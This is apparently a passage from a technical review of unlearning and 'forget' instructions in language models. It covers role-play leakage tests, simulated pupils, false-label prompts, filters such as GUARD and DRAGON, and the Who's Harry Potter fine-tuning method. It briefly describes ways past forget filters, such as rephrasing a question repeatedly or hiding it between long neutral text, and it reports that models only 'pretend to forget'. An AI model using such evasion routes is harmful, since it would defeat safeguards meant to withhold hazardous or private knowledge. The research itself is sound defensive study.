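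Each scene has a twin that differs only in the object and its hiding place. Zhang counted how often replies contained the hidden fact from their own scene and subtracted how often they contained the hidden fact from the twin, so that lucky guesses cancel out. The difference would be 100 points if every reply revealed its own scene's secret and zero if the characters only guessed.

Eleven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, averaged 67 points for speech in an unknown language and 72 points for speech out of earshot. Most of them understood the restriction. When Zhang asked them in a separate call, out of character, whether the character could understand the foreign speech, ten of the eleven were right in at least 87 per cent of scenes. The leak was just as large in the scenes they had judged correctly. One character complained of not understanding a word, then mentioned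 the parking lot where the object was hidden.

Five of the six proprietary models, which are available only through their developers' services, rarely leaked. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 reached at most 1 point in the main tests, Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9.0. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leaked more, reaching up to 35.8 points. All six passed on what they had heard in about 99 per cent of scenes where the character was allowed to know it, so the five models' low leakage doesn't come from withholding information in general.

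How well some models kept a secret depended on how the prompt presented the scene. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the data describing who could hear what. Combining four such changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Sonnet from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1. A developer who tests a forget instruction in only one format could easily misjudge how well a model follows it.

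The reliable remedy was to remove from the prompt whatever the character could not perceive, which cut the average leak of the open-weight models from 60.7 points to zero. This works because the secret is a sentence that software can delete, so the same method cannot remove a fact stored in a model's weights.

### Pupils who make too few mistakes

Pretending to be a child is harder in another way, because a child lacks skills as well as facts. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, gave six models a reading test that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had taken. They told the models to answer as a typical fifth-grader would and added that the student "may not always answer correctly". The models still answered between 95.6 and 98.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 68.7 per cent for the pupils in the comparison group.

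The spread of scores was also wrong because nearly every simulated pupil was excellent. Random guessing produced a distribution closer to the real one than any of the models did. Balog and Bakken also told two models to act as a below-average student. One largely failed to follow the instruction, and the other got more questions wrong but still didn't reproduce the real pupils' range of scores.

As in the role-play scenes, withholding information worked better than asking the model to ignore it. They had the model read the text, write down at most four facts from it and then answer from those notes alone. This narrowed the gap between Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite's average and the pupils' from 28.5 points to about 3. Keeping four facts at random worked about as well as letting the model choose them.

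Models role-playing students can score too low as well as too high. In *HACHIMI-II* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), role-played students scored about 82 per cent on a Brazilian science exam on which real students averaged 39 per cent, but about 50 per cent on Chinese third-grade mathematics, where real pupils averaged 83. The scores depended on the model and the prompt, and hardly at all on the real students. Jiang and colleagues got much closer, with simulated averages of 38.4 and 82.8 per cent, by asking the same model to predict what a student would do next from that student's past answers. The model can use the right answer to predict where a student would go wrong, but has to set it aside when acting the part.

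### Training a model to obey forget requests

All of these methods depend on what the model happens to have learned about following such instructions. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) trained the skill directly in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*. In their method, *in-context knowledge unlearning*, the prompt names something to forget between two special markers, and fine-tuning teaches the model what the markers mean. An organisation could then use one model that answers employees fully but withholds the same facts from outsiders.

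Each training example consists of a marked item $u$, a question $q$ and a target answer. If the marked item is "Paris" and the question is where the Eiffel Tower stands, the target is the word "forgot". If the marked item is "Japan", the target is the ordinary answer $r$. The loss adds up both kinds of example, with $F$ for those where the model should forget and $R$ for the rest:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i\in F}\log P_\theta(\text{“forgot”}\mid u_i,q_i)\;-\;\sum_{i\in R}\log P_\theta(r_i\mid u_i,q_i)$$

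This is the usual unlearning objective with a fixed refusal as the desired response, except that the forget target is part of the input. The model has to learn to compare the marked item with the answer it would otherwise give. It can't succeed by memorizing a list of forbidden items, because the tests use items that were never marked in training.

Takashiro and colleagues trained models on questions about real authors from the TOFU benchmark, then tested them on other author questions and on general facts. The table shows how often, in per cent, the models answered "forgot" when they should have and answered correctly when the marked item was irrelevant.

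| Model | Authors: forgot | Authors: answered | World facts: forgot | World facts: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 85.0 | 80.0 | 92.3 | 42.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 100.0 | 80.0 | 89.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 90.0 | 75.0 | 46.2 | 74.4 |

With five worked examples in the prompt and no training, Llama-2-7B answered "forgot" to nearly everything. On questions about authors, it got 90 per cent of the forget questions right but only 25 per cent of the others. Training balanced the two much better on authors and barely changed scores on general tests such as HellaSwag. Results were worse on world facts, where the Llama models answered fewer than half of the permitted questions correctly and Mistral obeyed fewer than half of the forget requests. The author scores are rough. They move in steps of five points, which implies about 20 questions of each kind, and a separate comparison of training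 methods gave Llama-2-7B scores of 95 and 85 per cent on the two kinds instead of 85 and 80.

The researchers then looked inside the trained models. A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, $h_l$, to the next. After the last layer, a matrix $W_u$ converts the numbers into a score for every token. The *logit lens* applies that final conversion to the earlier layers,

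$$\text{logitlens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}(\text{LN}(h_l)\,W_u),$$

where LN rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It gives a rough idea of which word the model would produce if it stopped at layer $l$.

For the Eiffel Tower question, "Paris" appeared as the model processed the tokens that close the user's turn, whether the marked item was "Paris" or "Japan". "Forgot" became likely only at the last of those tokens, and only in the last layer. Takashiro and colleagues conclude that the models "pretend to forget", working out the answer and then replacing it at the end. This makes sense, since the training rewards a model for checking its answer against the marked item, and it needs an answer to do that.

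The averages are less clear than that example. A score for how consistently the right answer ranked first across the layers was 0.14 for Llama-2-7B and 0.26 for Mistral-7B on world facts, and 0.03 or less on authors. The lens often found no trace of the answer, but the answer may still have been there. When the researchers trained only the last layer, the score fell to zero or nearly zero, although such training can't have erased anything from the earlier layers. The lens can therefore confirm only that an answer is present. Tests that try to recover the knowledge are better suited to checking whether it is absent.

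### What improves with capability

Better models are better at leaving out what an instruction rules out. The role-play results show this for proprietary models, and more thinking can also help. At a higher reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 5.5's leak of speech in an unknown language fell from 26 to 3 points. Size alone doesn't have this effect, and how developers train a model seems to matter more. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the leak rose from 14 points in the 0.8-billion-parameter model to 83 points in the 9-billion-parameter model, perhaps because the smallest model made less use of the scene overall. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, leaked more than 70 points.

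Models don't improve in the same way at keeping knowledge from influencing their judgements. In the forecasting test, the three reasoning models wrote the cleanest explanations but kept a larger advantage (0.097 on the Brier scale, against 0.067 for the other six) on the questions they were supposed to know nothing about. With so few models the difference could be chance, but the results show no sign of progress. In the reading test, GPT-5.4 was a less realistic pupil than the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, with 97.4 per cent against 95.8.

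These findings are compatible with the success of reasoning models on the counterfactual questions. The question about the date of the Olympics has a definite answer, and a model can work out the original plan from the fact that the Games were postponed. A forecast has no such answer, because the model would have to estimate how confident it would have been without the evidence, and it could not do this by leaving out any particular statement. People find this hard too, and psychologists call the difficulty the curse of knowledge.

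A strong current model would therefore probably answer the office-rent question without mentioning the pandemic, and might describe the market as analysts saw it in 2019. The probability it gave for a fall in rents would deserve less trust. That assessment could change if the forecasting test were repeated with current models, because the newest OpenAI model it included was GPT-5.1, a generation behind the GPT-6 Sol used in the role-play test.

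## False examples in the prompt, and filters that catch forbidden questions

Some models don't follow a bare instruction to forget, and those that do often get worse at answering unrelated questions. Researchers have tried to get more models to follow the instruction by putting false examples in the prompt. To preserve answers to unrelated questions, they have built filters that act only when a question or answer concerns the material to be forgotten. Neither approach changes the model's weights.

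### Examples with the wrong label

A language model can pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023), in *In-Context Unlearning*, used it to cancel the effect of individual training examples. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model to label film reviews as positive or negative, and a reviewer asks it to delete a favourable review. Following their template, the company could give the model a prompt like this:

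```
Slow to start, but I left the cinema happy.  Negative
A dull film with nothing to say.             Negative
The best comedy of the year.                 Positive
I wanted my money back.                      Negative
A warm and clever script.                    Positive
Slow to start, but I left the cinema happy.
```

The first line is the review to forget, with its label flipped from positive to negative. The next four lines are other training examples with their correct labels. The last line is the query, and the model's next token is its answer. The query here repeats the review to forget, because any trace of the training should be clearest there.

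A model that had never seen the review would probably still judge it positive, but with less confidence, so the false label is meant to lower the model's confidence rather than make it answer "Negative". If training raised the probability of "Positive" from 0.90 to 0.99, the false label should bring it back to about 0.90. The correct examples keep it from falling much further.

To test this, Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned Bloom and Llama-2 models on 25,000 examples from each of several datasets, including film reviews, product reviews and news articles. They then compared models that had trained on a forget set and unlearned it with models that had never trained on it, using a likelihood ratio:

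$$\hat\Lambda = \frac{\prod_{(x,y)\in D_f} p_U\big(\ell(f(x),y)\big)}{\prod_{(x,y)\in D_f} p_R\big(\ell(f(x),y)\big)}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss of the model $f$ on a forget example, $p_U$ is how likely such a loss is among the unlearned models, and $p_R$ is how likely it is among models that never saw the example. A high ratio suggests that the model was once trained on the forget set. The researchers set the threshold so that the test gave a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases. If unlearning were perfect, the test would also detect only 1 per cent of the unlearned cases.

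With a 1.1-billion-parameter Bloom model and forget sets of 1 to 20 examples, false examples came closer to that ideal than gradient ascent did in 14 of 16 comparisons. The method also worked slightly better in larger models, cutting detection by 42 per cent in the smallest Bloom model and 54 per cent in the largest.

However, on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, the test detected only 2.5 per cent of cases even before unlearning. After the model unlearned ten examples, the test detected 1.4 per cent, but accuracy fell from 72.2 to 60.3 per cent. With five examples to forget, accuracy fell only from 72.0 to 68.7 per cent.

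The method worked less well when the researchers left the first label correct or flipped the label of a random review instead. When the prompt included only two correct examples, the false label affected the model too strongly, which made the forgotten review easier to detect than if they had done nothing.

### Why the method needs a short list of answers

Classification suits this method because a wrong answer is easy to write. A review has two possible labels and a news article in these tests had four, so a single false example directly affects the probability of the correct label. A question about the plot of a novel has no opposite answer, and nobody could list every question that might reveal the plot. For SQuAD, the researchers had to use random answers from other questions. They say that it is unclear how to use the method for open-ended text, and that large deletion requests are infeasible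 with the current design because every deletion makes the prompt longer.

Later tests on other tasks gave mixed results. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned models on the first Harry Potter book, then measured how much their continuations of its text differed from those of a model not trained on it. A gap of zero is a perfect match. For Llama-2-7B, the gap was 3.66 without unlearning, 2.56 with false examples and 0.49 with a plain instruction. For the smaller OPT-2.7B, false examples worked better than the instruction, leaving a gap of 1.01 compared with 1.39.

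*DRAGON* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split on WMDP, whose questions have only four possible answers. Zephyr-7B practically ignores a plain instruction, but false examples lowered its biology accuracy from 64.3 to 51.1 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 73.1 per cent to 52.8 with false examples and to 45.1 with the instruction. False examples therefore seem most useful for models that follow instructions poorly.

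Instruction tuning may explain why false examples in the prompt work less well on chatbots. According to *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), models with only pretraining can follow flipped labels to some extent, but instruction tuning weakens this ability. Instruction-tuned models gave the true labels so often that, scored against the flipped labels, they did well below random guessing. The models in the original experiments had been fine-tuned on the classification task itself, so the results may not carry over to a general assistant.

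### Filtering questions and answers

A filter is software that checks whether a question, or the model's answer to it, concerns the forget target. If so, the filter alters the prompt or replaces the answer. Otherwise the user gets the model's normal output.

Applying the instruction only to questions about the forbidden topic can prevent a great deal of damage. Wang and colleagues told Llama-2-7B that it knew nothing about two of TOFU's invented authors and should answer questions about them incorrectly. The model then retained only 4 per cent of the knowledge it should have had about the other authors. When a trained classifier restricted the same instruction to questions about the two, the model retained 84 per cent, compared with 85 per cent without any instruction.

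Thaker and colleagues filtered the answers on TOFU, where their own forget instruction had failed. They compared four ways of deciding whether an answer concerned a forgotten author: asking GPT-4, asking an ordinary Llama-2-7B, training a small classifier on top of a frozen Llama-2-7B, and searching for the author's name. In the table, "forget" is the percentage of forbidden questions the system declined to answer, and "retain" is the percentage of permitted questions it answered correctly.

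| Filter | 2 authors: forget | 2 authors: retain | 10 authors: forget | 10 authors: retain | 20 authors: forget | 20 authors: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.0 | 99.8 | 97.5 | 99.6 | 92.2 | 99.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 82.5 | 75.3 | 99.5 | 9.9 | 92.5 | 21.2 |
| Trained classifier | 97 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 93 |
| Name search | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 92 | 100 |

With ten authors to forget, Llama-2-7B flagged nearly every question, and only a tenth of the permitted questions got a correct answer. GPT-4 did much better, but it had invented the authors itself, and a hospital could not send it private records for checking. The trained classifier avoids the privacy problem because it runs on a single graphics card.

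Searching for names caught every forbidden question when the model had to forget two authors, but missed 6 to 8 per cent in the larger sets. It never blocked a permitted answer. Theי search worked because nearly every TOFU question names the one author it concerns. Real questions about a person may give only a job title and a town, or ask about a relative. Success on TOFU therefore doesn't show that a system can recognize its forget target when the question doesn't name it. Thaker and colleagues recommend building benchmarks with less obvious connections between items. The name search also broke one of TOFU's measures, which divides by the probability of a correct answer. Most of the correct answers contain the author's name, so the filter reduced that probability to zero.

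For WMDP they had to filter the questions instead, because a one-letter answer gives no clue to its subject. They asked Llama-2-7B whether a question involved topics such as biology or computer science and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If the filter classed the question as unsuitable, the software added "Give a random incorrect answer" to the prompt. Biology accuracy fell to 47.5 per cent, about the same as with an unfiltered instruction, so many forbidden questions still got a correct answer. The filter did reduce the side effects, as MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.5 points instead of 12.

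### Corrupting the question

*Embedding-corrupted prompts*, the method that Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, does not rely on the model to follow an instruction. They train a separate classifier to estimate the probability $p_C(x)$ that a question $x$ concerns the forget target. If this reaches a threshold $\tau$, the software adds noise to the question before the model processes it:

$$\hat y = \begin{cases} h(\text{Corrupt}(e;\sigma)) & \text{if } p_C(x) \ge \tau \\ h(e) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

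The letter $e$ stands for the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the question's tokens inside the model, and $h$ stands for the model's response to them. The noise changes only the first number in each list. Its strength, $\sigma$, is the only other thing the method has to learn. Software tries slightly stronger and weaker noise, then moves $\sigma$ in whichever direction brings the model's scores closer to those expected after retraining. For a four-option test, the target score can be 25 per cent.

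On WMDP biology, five models scored between 23.2 and 26.7 per cent, and their MMLU scores did not change. The researchers tuned the noise on Zephyr-7B with 100 synthetic questions and reused the setting for the others, including one with 236 billion parameters. The method could also suppress one subject without affecting a closely related one. Zephyr's accuracy in economics, which a plain instruction had failed to reduce, fell to 20.6 per cent, while its accuracy in econometrics stayed at 47.4 per cent.

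These results depend on the classifier. Wang and colleagues tested a version based on RoBERTa, a small language model, and it recognized only 84.2 per cent of the biology questions. If Zephyr had answered the unrecognized questions normally and guessed on the others, it would have scored about 31 per cent, not the reported 24.7. Liu and colleagues also used a small Llama model as a classifier, which may explain the difference.

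On TOFU, the outputs were very close to the retrained model's by the researchers' measures. However, users may get an answer to a garbled version of their question without any warning.

### Blocking words during generation

Deng and colleagues let the model read the question normally and restrict what it can write. Their system, GUARD, uses a small classifier trained on the model's internal representation of each question. When the classifier flags a question, the software finds the most similar answer in the forget set and has another language model pick out the phrases that reveal the information to be forgotten. If the answer is that an author's father was a civil engineer, the forbidden phrase might be "civil engineer".

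The model then develops several partial answers at once, a procedure called beam search. At each step the software gives every possible next token $t_{n+1}$ a cost,

$$C = -\log P(t_{n+1}\mid t_1,\dots,t_n) + \mathcal{P}_{\text{match}} + \mathcal{P}_{\text{meaning}},$$

and keeps the cheapest continuations. The first term is low for tokens that the model considers probable. The match penalty is infinite if the text ends in any part of a forbidden phrase, and the meaning penalty is infinite if the last word is too close in meaning to one. The model therefore can't write "civil engineer" and has to continue with something else it considers likely.

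On TOFU with two authors to forget, Llama-2-7B's answers overlapped with the true ones by 0.39, close to the retrained model's 0.41. Forget quality, the p-value for similarity to the retrained model, was 0.165, compared with 0.0005 for a plain instruction and 0.0005 for false examples. Performance on everything else did not change. Without the check on meaning, forget quality dropped to 0.003, so blocking the exact words isn't enough.

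GUARD removed too much knowledge of MUSE's news articles. The model's score on questions about them fell to 4.9, while a model retrained without the articles scores 33.1, presumably because it can guess some answers or has learned them elsewhere. The privacy measure overshot its target of zero and reached 109.6, so the model's unusually poor recall of the articles could reveal which ones were removed. Deng and colleagues caution that this measure is unreliable because the articles differ in date.

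### Writing an instruction for each question

DRAGON, the system that Wang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, returns to instructions but writes a new one for each forbidden question. It keeps a store of paraphrased questions about the forget target, without their answers. For private individuals, it scores an incoming question $x$ as

$$f(x, D_u) = \text{EM}(x) + \max_{e_u\in D_u}\text{sim}(e_u,e) + I\big(p_F(x)>\tau_1\big).$$

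The first term is 1 if the question contains a forgotten name. The second is the question's similarity to the closest entry in the store $D_u$. The third is 1 if a trained classifier labels the question as private. If the total exceeds a threshold, a second language model, fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples, writes step-by-step guidance on how to handle the question. The software adds this guidance and a relevant policy to the prompt. For TOFU, it also adds made-up facts about the author.

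This detector recognized 98.9 per cent of WMDP's biology questions. With the full system, biology accuracy fell to 25.3 per cent for Zephyr-7B and 26.2 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, with almost no loss on MMLU. A detailed instruction can evidently work even on a model that a short one has no effect on. But the test takes the most probable of the four letters as the answer, and when a model is about to refuse, that choice may be close to arbitrary. The low scores may therefore reflect refusal more than convincing ignorance.

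On TOFU, Wang and colleagues used a deviation score that is lower when a model reveals less about the forgotten authors and more about the others. With two authors to forget, DRAGON had the best score in the comparison, 21.4. The retrained model scored 41.1, and the simple instruction with a filter scored 43.5. If the goal is to resemble the retrained model, DRAGON's added components made the result worse than the simple method's.

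### What these systems cost to run

False examples make every prompt longer, even when the user isn't asking about the forbidden topic. Filters don't lengthen ordinary prompts, but they have to check every question or answer. Forbidden questions take more computation, since GUARD has to explore several answers and DRAGON has to run a second language model.

The operator also has to keep a record of what the model should forget. A prompt with false examples contains the deleted data, and Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to extract it. GUARD needs the original answers, so a company that deletes someone's record from its training data would have to keep a copy for the filter. DRAGON stores no answers. For private individuals it keeps only numerical representations of paraphrased questions, but it still needs a list of names. Putting names in the prompt may also draw attention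 to an obscure secret.

Even a small rate of false alarms can affect many people. Suppose a chatbot receives a million questions a day, 100 of which concern the forget target. A filter that catches all 100 but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others would interfere with about 10,000 harmless questions. The same error rate looks negligible on TOFU, where up to a tenth of the questions are forbidden. Missed questions are more serious when the forget target is dangerous, because an attacker can keep rephrasing a question until it gets through. Liu and colleagues point out that if the classifier reads only the beginning or end of a prompt, someone could hide a question between long stretches of neutral text. They suggest checking the prompt in overlapping pieces. Filters, like forget instructions, don't help once the weights are public.

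More forget targets make the work harder, as Llama-2-7B's results with ten and 20 authors show. Thaker and colleagues concede that fine-tuning may be the better choice when there are many requests, but it can fail then too. In tests by Wang and colleagues, gradient ascent reduced Llama-2-7B's general performance on TOFU to zero when the model had to forget ten authors, while with DRAGON it stayed the same for 20. A company that handles privacy requests might have to make a model forget thousands of people, many with similar names, and none of these TOFU tests went beyond 20.

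## Replacing each telling word with a generic one: the Who's Harry Potter method

Prompts and filters stop working as soon as someone runs the model without them. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) of Microsoft changed the weights instead, so that the unlearning would be part of the model itself. They used Llama-2-7B, a small chat model that Meta had pretrained for over 184,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Fine-tuning it to unlearn the books took one or two GPU-hours. Afterwards, the model's answers described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director, and named a talking cat and a dragon as his two best friends.

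### What would a model that never read the books predict?

Eldan and Russinovich estimated what a model that had never been trained on the novels would predict next at every token in them. They call this the *generic prediction*. They then fine-tuned the model to make these predictions when given the original text. This is training on substitute completions one token at a time, whereas other researchers write substitutes for whole answers.

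"Who's Harry Potter?" uses two unfinished sentences to explain why its method does not simply reverse the loss. In the first, Harry Potter goes up to someone and says "Hello. My name is". If the next word in the text is "Harry", gradient ascent makes that word less likely. But a reader who knows English can predict it from the start of the sentence without having read the books, so the training would damage the model's understanding of "my name is". Most tokens in a novel can likewise be predicted from knowledge of the language, without knowing the plot.

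The second sentence is "Harry Potter's two best friends are". The model gives nearly all the probability to "Ron" and "Hermione". Gradient ascent pushes only weakly on a token with a very high probability, so making "Ron" unlikely would take a great many steps, and the model would then predict "Hermione" instead. The training has to supply a plausible alternative unrelated to the books.

### Training a model that knows the books even better

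No one can simply reverse a model's training on a book, but it is easy to train the model on the book further. Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for three passes over the Harry Potter novels (2.1 million tokens) and another million tokens of generated blog posts, discussions and encyclopedia-style entries about them. The resulting *reinforced model* brings up Harry Potter with very little prompting. Given only "His best friends were", it names Ron and Hermione.

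Words that belong to the books should be the ones that the reinforced model expects more strongly than the original, or *baseline*, model does. If $v$ is the list of raw scores (logits) from which a model computes its probabilities, the first estimate of the generic prediction is

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}}\big)$$

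ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula lowers the score of each token that the extra training made more likely and leaves the other scores unchanged. The strength of the correction is set by $\alpha$, for which Eldan and Russinovich used 5.

Suppose the text so far is "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw". The scores below for three possible next tokens are invented.

| Token | Baseline | Reinforced | Increase | Generic score |
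|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 10 | 11 | 1 | 10 − 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Hermione | 9.5 | 10.2 | 0.7 | 9.5 − 5 × 0.7 = 6 |
| his | 7 | 6.8 | none | 7 |

"Ron" had the highest score at first, but now "his" does, and the sentence might continue with "his teacher". If these were the only three tokens, the probability of "his" would rise from 3 to 67 per cent. Without the ReLU, "his" would have scored 8, because the formula would have raised its score in response to a small decrease that may have happened by chance during training.

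The formula fails when the extra training lowers the score of the name that the baseline model already favours. Eldan and Russinovich imagine a sentence in which Harry leaves Dumbledore's office, excited about a discovery, and sets off to find someone. The baseline model might favour "Ron" here, while the reinforced model, which predicts the plot more accurately, favours "Hermione". Suppose "Ron" goes from 10 to 9.8 and "Hermione" from 9.5 to 10.6 (invented scores again). The formula cuts "Hermione" to 4 but leaves "Ron" at 10. Among the three tokens, the probability of "Ron" rises from 60 to 95 per cent, and the fine-tuning would then teach the model the name it was supposed to forget.

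A second failure occurs with names that the model already predicts with high probability, because more training barely raises their scores. If the score for "Ron" starts at 15 and rises to 15.2, the formula lowers it only to 14, still far above the score for "his". A larger $\alpha$ would lower it further but would also magnify every accidental increase in the score of a harmless word.

### Translating the books

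The second way of estimating the generic prediction is to remove the clues that a text is about Harry Potter before giving it to the model. Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 random passages and asked it to list the names and expressions peculiar to the books, each with a replacement that would fit the text equally well. The combined lists made a dictionary of about 1,500 entries. In the sample they print, Harry becomes Jon, Ron becomes Tom, Hogwarts becomes Mystic Academy and Quidditch becomes Skyball. The dictionary also replaces whole phrases, such as the oath that opens the Marauder's Map.

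Software then replaces the terms throughout the novels, and the baseline model predicts each next token in the translated text. The model predicts "magic" or something about Hogwarts after "Harry Potter studies", but might predict art or the sciences after "Jon studies". The predictions from the translated text become the training labels for the original sentence, which still contains Harry's name.

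Eldan and Russinovich want the model to forget the link between Harry Potter and magic, so the training text has to keep some names and replace others with generic words. The model reads "Harry Potter" and learns to continue with something ordinary. Making the model treat the word "Harry" as if it were "Jon" would be simpler, but a user could then agree on a new name for Harry, ask about him under that name and translate the answer back.

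The last step combines the two estimates. Eldan and Russinovich describe this as applying the formula above, but the algorithm they print differs from it in one important respect. It starts from the baseline model's scores on the *translated* text and measures the increase from there:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{translated}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{translated}}\big)$$

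The reinforced model still reads the original text. This change seems to repair both failures. In the sentence about Dumbledore's office, suppose that "Ron" and "Hermione" each score only 4 on the translated text, where neither name appears, and "his" scores 7. The reinforced model's scores on the original text are still 9.8 for "Ron", 10.6 for "Hermione" and 6.8 for "his". "Ron" now falls to 4 − 5 × 5.8 = −25 and "Hermione" to −29, while "his" stays at 7. It no longer matters which name the reinforced model scores higher, or how strongly the baseline model predicted either one, because both names score far higher on the original text than on the translation.

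At each position, the token with the highest combined score becomes the label. Eldan and Russinovich give an example in which Hermione clutches at Ron as the group searches for a cup. In the labels, "Ron" becomes "her", "Harry" becomes "Jack", the first part of "Ravenclaw" becomes "the", and the characters direct their "gaze" into every corner instead of their wands. Finally, the baseline model trains on the original text with these labels for two passes. It learns to predict "Jack" just after reading "Hermione" and "Ron", so the training works against the associations in the contexts that used to trigger them.

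### "Hi, my name is Jon"

Replacing names with the dictionary can also teach the model to change a character's name partway through a sentence. Suppose the book has the sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'". In the translation both names become Jon, so the baseline model predicts "Jon" after "my name is", because Jon appears earlier in the sentence. That prediction becomes the label for the original sentence, which still starts with Harry, so the model being trained learns that Harry introduces himself as Jon. Eldan and Russinovich found that models trained this way did produce such inconsistent text.

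They fixed this in two ways. They divide the text into blocks of 512 tokens and count a dictionary term towards the loss only the first time it occurs in a block, so the second "Harry" in the sentence adds nothing to the loss. They also lower the score of a replacement once the original term has appeared, which makes "Jon" an unlikely label after "Harry". Because "Mystic Academy" and "Hogwarts" have different numbers of tokens, the software also has to record which position in the translation corresponds to which in the book.

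### How much familiarity was left

Eldan and Russinovich tested what the model had forgotten on 300 prompts, which GPT-4 had written from passages of the books. GPT-4 then sorted the model's completions into four groups:

- those that revealed names or details unique to the books,
- those with typical themes, such as wizards, that the prompt had not suggested,
- those that might be lucky guesses,
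- those that showed no familiarity.

Only the first two groups counted towards the *familiarity score*, and a completion in the first group counted five times as much as one in the second. Eldan and Russinovich don't explain how they scaled the total, so readers can't convert a score of 0.290 into a number of prompts. They found GPT-4 inaccurate at the job and read the final model's completions themselves.

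A second score does not require a judge. For 30 of the prompts, the researchers sorted the likely next tokens by hand into generic ones and ones that revealed knowledge of the books, then averaged the total probability of the revealing tokens. The table shows both scores over the course of fine-tuning, along with the model's accuracy on seven general tests. The last column is for a model trained with the dictionary alone, with settings chosen to match the full method's familiarity score.

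| | Before | 20 steps | 80 steps | 120 steps | Dictionary alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, completions | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.007 | 0.007 | matched |
| Familiarity, probabilities | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.011 | 0.006 | – |
| ARC-challenge | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.416 | 0.414 | 0.40 |
| ARC-easy | 0.744 | 0.746 | 0.728 | 0.724 | 0.70 |
| BoolQ | 0.807 | 0.802 | 0.798 | 0.796 | 0.79 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.560 | 0.557 | 0.54 |
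| OpenBookQA | 0.338 | 0.336 | 0.334 | 0.328 | 0.33 |
| PIQA | 0.767 | 0.775 | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.75 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.665 | 0.657 | 0.61 |

Nearly nine tenths of the fall in the first score came in the first 20 steps, with almost no loss of general ability. Even after 120 steps, that loss was small compared with the loss from gradient ascent. But the familiarity scores probably make the method look somewhat better than it is, because GPT-4's ratings were also used to choose the training settings, apparently on the same prompts.

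The probabilities of single words show more clearly what happened. In one prompt, Harry climbs the headmaster's tower to tell something to "Professor", and the baseline model put 72 per cent on a token that begins "Dumbledore" and 28 per cent on one that begins "McGonagall". After 20 steps these had fallen to 13 and 19 per cent, while "S" had risen from zero to 25 per cent and "Qu" to 4 per cent. These are presumably the beginnings of Snape and Quirrell, two other teachers at the school. So for a while the model moved from one right name to the next, as Eldan and Russinovich had feared would happen with a reversed loss. By 100 steps those names had gone too, and the probability was spread over many unremarkable word beginnings.

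Other associations faded less completely. The baseline model predicted "forehead" with certainty as the next word in a sentence about a Defence Against the Dark Arts class that broke off at "the scar on his". After 120 steps, "hand" was the most likely completion at 62 per cent, but "forehead" still had 19 per cent. A forehead is a natural place for a scar, so it's hard to say how much of that 19 per cent comes from memory of the books. Checking only the most likely completion would have missed it and made the unlearning look complete.

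### Which half does the work

Eldan and Russinovich also tested the two halves of the method separately. With the reinforced model but no dictionary, the familiarity score apparently never fell by more than about 30 per cent under any settings they tried, and the model still named Ron and Hermione as Harry's best friends. The formula's second failure would lead one to expect this, since the reinforced model has little to add when a name is already famous.

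The dictionary alone could match the full method's familiarity score, but it lowered performance more on most of the general tests. The largest drop was on WinoGrande, from 0.663 to 0.61. Its questions require working out which of two people or things a sentence refers to, so it may be especially sensitive to training that swaps names. The dictionary evidently accounts for most of the forgetting, and adding the reinforced model can achieve the same familiarity score with less damage to general performance.

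### Leaks and limits

Eldan and Russinovich looked for leaks themselves and found a few. When they asked for famous fictional schools, the fine-tuned model still listed "Hogwarts School for Magic", though it attributed the school to a "Harry Hex" series by another writer. It also completed a sentence about the wizarding insult for people of non-magical parentage with the correct word, "Mudblood". They regard all the leaks as things a person could learn from Wikipedia without reading the novels. They suspect the leaks occurred because their forget set left out material from outside the books, such as merchandise and theme parks, that the model's pretraining data presumably included.

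The method may also remove too much, making the model forget encyclopedia articles about the novels as well as the novels themselves. Eldan and Russinovich assume that a little fine-tuning on such articles would restore what was lost.

The authors acknowledge that the Harry Potter books were a favourable example, because they are full of invented words and unusual names, which make good dictionary entries. GPT-4 had also very likely read the books, which may have helped it find the entries and replace them sensibly. Preliminary experiments suggested that a model can extract the right terms from a text it doesn't know. The authors also propose finding terms by counting unusual word sequences, but they left a thorough study to others.

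The method is harder to apply to non-fiction, because a textbook has fewer expressions of its own and much of what it teaches consists of ideas rather than names. Replacing "sulphur" with another element throughout a chemistry book would produce false chemistry rather than the predictions of a model that had never studied the subject. Eldan and Russinovich expect that the method would need changes to handle such material, which includes most of the hazardous knowledge that safety researchers want to remove.

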